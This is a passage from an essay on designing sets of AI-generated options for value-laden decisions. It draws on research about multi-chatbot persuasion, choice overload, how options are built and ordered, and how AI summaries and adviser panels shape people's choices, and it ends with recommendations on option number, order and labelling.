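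*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) offers a closer comparison for questions of value. In the study, 94 people discussed two social issues with one, three or five chatbots, all of which took the same side. The content of the discussion was the same however many chatbots presented it, so extra chatbots added no new arguments. People's opinions still moved further towards the chatbots' side with three or five chatbots than with one. Five chatbots did not move opinions further than three, and with five, more people rejected the arguments and moved the other way.

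A set of similar answers could therefore make one view seem normal, as well as leaving less room for others. If a grieving user asks for four replies and gets four secular ones, a secular response may seem like the norm, even though a single model wrote all four. The evidence for this is indirect, since the chatbots in Song's study were trying to persuade people, whereas a set of replies usually isn't meant to.

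### Jam and the cost of too much choice

In the prediction tasks, people had at most two possible answers, however many advisers they had. Research on choice overload is therefore more relevant to the size of an option set. Choice overload is the idea that adding options can make people less willing to choose or less satisfied with their choice.

In an experiment published in 2000, the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store, sometimes with six jams and sometimes with 24. The larger display attracted more shoppers, but only 3% of them bought a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one. In another experiment, people who chose a chocolate from 30 options rated it 5.5 out of 7, while those who chose from six rated theirs 6.3.

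These results are famous, but later ones were mixed. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 results from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average overload effect of a larger assortment was 0.02 standard deviations, practically zero. But the results varied widely, and people who knew the products well or already had clear preferences tended to benefit from more options. Scheibehenne had also repeated the jam experiment in a German supermarket and found no overload.

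*When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 results from 7,202 people and found a significant overload effect after accounting for circumstances. Overload was more likely when the task was difficult, the options were complex, or people were unsure of their preferences or wanted to choose with little effort.

The two analyses are compatible if satisfaction rises and then falls as options are added, and the best number of options differs from case to case. Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, argue that the pattern of conflicting results points to such a curve. Suppose satisfaction falls equally fast on either side of its peak. An experiment that compares six options with 24 will then show overload if the peak is at eight, no difference if it is at 15, and higher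 satisfaction with more options if it is at 30. The average effect across these three cases could easily be near zero.

Post-selection for plural values often meets the conditions for choice overload. By definition, no option in a Pareto-optimal set beats another on every objective. Energy plans and treatment plans are also complex, and many reviewers discover what they want only while looking at the options. A planner who has compared hospital sites for 20 years could probably manage a longer list than a resident seeing them for the first time.

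But these experiments offer little guidance on whether to show three options or five. In Scheibehenne's collection, the small sets had seven options on average and the large ones 34. The experiments also measured satisfaction, sales or consumption, not whether people's choices reflected their values. And putting off a choice matters more for a city that needs a hospital site than for a shopper who leaves without jam.

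### Building a plan by adding or removing

When reviewers build an option themselves, the procedure can influence the result. In *Generating policy alternatives for decision making*, Hämäläinen, Lahtinen and Virtanen (2024) asked 429 people, mostly students in Finland, to choose eight of 15 measures that would each cut carbon emissions by the same amount. Everyone did the task twice, in random order, once by adding measures to an empty basket and once by removing seven from a full one.

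Only 35% of people ended up with the same basket both times. The differences were usually small, with about seven of the eight measures in both baskets. People may have changed their minds because they learned something from the first attempt.

Comparing only first attempts removes the effect of learning. In this comparison, 63% of the people who added measures included energy conservation in transport, compared with 48% of those who removed them. This difference remains significant after the usual correction for making 15 comparisons. None of the other 14 measures differed significantly. The procedure therefore seems to have clearly affected the choice of one measure, with little sign that it changed people's overall priorities.

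Removing measures took 20% longer and felt harder, although it required one fewer step. Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest that starting with all the measures may encourage people to think about how they fit together. Another possible reason is that people dislike giving things up. One participant said that after removing the obviously bad measures, "it feels like a loss when you remove more strategies".

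A designer could use this instability by having reviewers build a plan both ways and then showing them the differences. If someone includes a bus line when adding features but drops it when removing them, they need to reconsider the bus line.

### What people read first

The order in which people see AI output also matters. In an experiment in *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 Americans rated four products after reading the product description, then again after reading each of two further sources, an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of four actual reviews. Some people always saw the summary first and others always saw the reviews first.

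The AI summary moved people's attitudes in its own direction by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they read it first, but by only about 0.4 when they read it second. The customer reviews had about the same influence in either position. People rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summary sometimes influenced them more. It is reasonable to give a summary less weight after reading some of the reviews, since it may add little. But people who read the summary first gave it more weight than they seemed to realise.

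The order of a list also affects which option people choose. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people choosing from randomly ordered lists favoured the early positions far more than most of the language models did. A company that tests an option set on simulated users, as Ceyhan did with ParetoChat, could therefore greatly underestimate the advantage of being listed first.

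### When advisers can disagree without error

If five advisers split 3–2 on whether a hospital will cost more than 100 million, at least two of them are wrong. But they might split 3–2 between sites B and D because three give more weight to money and two to keeping people in their homes. If the sites are on a par, neither group has made a mistake.

The size of the majority also means something different here than in the prediction tasks, where a unanimous panel was good evidence because each adviser had learned from past cases with known outcomes. Five advisers that all minimise cost would unanimously recommend site A, but their agreement would show only that a designer had given them the same objective. The designer could also turn a 3–2 majority for B into a 3–2 majority for D by replacing one adviser.

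Lower confidence may not be a fault either. Someone predicting an income wants to end up both right and sure, but a choice between B and D may leave a person less sure because they have noticed what someone would lose with either site. Helping people notice this is part of the purpose of an option set. People's tendency to keep their first answer when advice is divided probably does carry over to choices like this one. A reviewer who finds the options bewildering may fall back on the cheapest site or the chatbot's default answer, and the other options then make no difference.

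### Number, order and labels

This evidence tentatively supports showing three or four options first, with more available on request, and letting experienced reviewers and people with clear preferences start with more. The strongest reasons for starting with three or four come from earlier cases. The expected gain shrinks quickly after the third independent option, and the doctors using BRIGHT found that examining five plans closely slowed them down without helping. The adviser experiment adds only that more advice does not reliably help.

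Reviewers should see the options before any AI summary or recommendation, in an order shuffled separately for each reviewer. In a committee, shuffling stops the same option from having the advantage of first place every time. It does less for a person choosing alone, who may still favour whichever option comes first. That person could look at the list again in a different order before deciding.

Asking reviewers for a first choice before they see any advice would show how far the advice moved them, but it might also make them less willing to change that choice. Everyone in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment gave a first answer, so the results cannot show which effect is stronger.

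Labels should state what each option does, which value it serves and what it gives up. For site B, a label could read "3 million more than the cheapest site, 5 households evicted, no bus line". "Recommended by four of five AI systems" would be a poor label because people may treat agreement as evidence of correctness. If four options rest on the same value, the designer should group them under one heading so they don't look like independent support.

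Names and faces seem to matter less. In a second study, Tsuchiya and Baba gave 88 people panels of three advisers with photographs, names and a conversational style. Compared with plain advisers, these did not significantly change accuracy or reliance, but people found them more useful on the dating task and felt more in control of their decisions on the income task. Some also felt pressure from the human-like panel, and one called an adviser named William "a bit pushy". On the income task, people who felt more of this pressure switched to the panel's answer more often.

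To test this advice directly, researchers could give people a real decision with no agreed right answer and randomly vary the number, order and labels of the options. Two weeks later, they could show the same people the options in a new order and ask whether they would make the same choice again and why.
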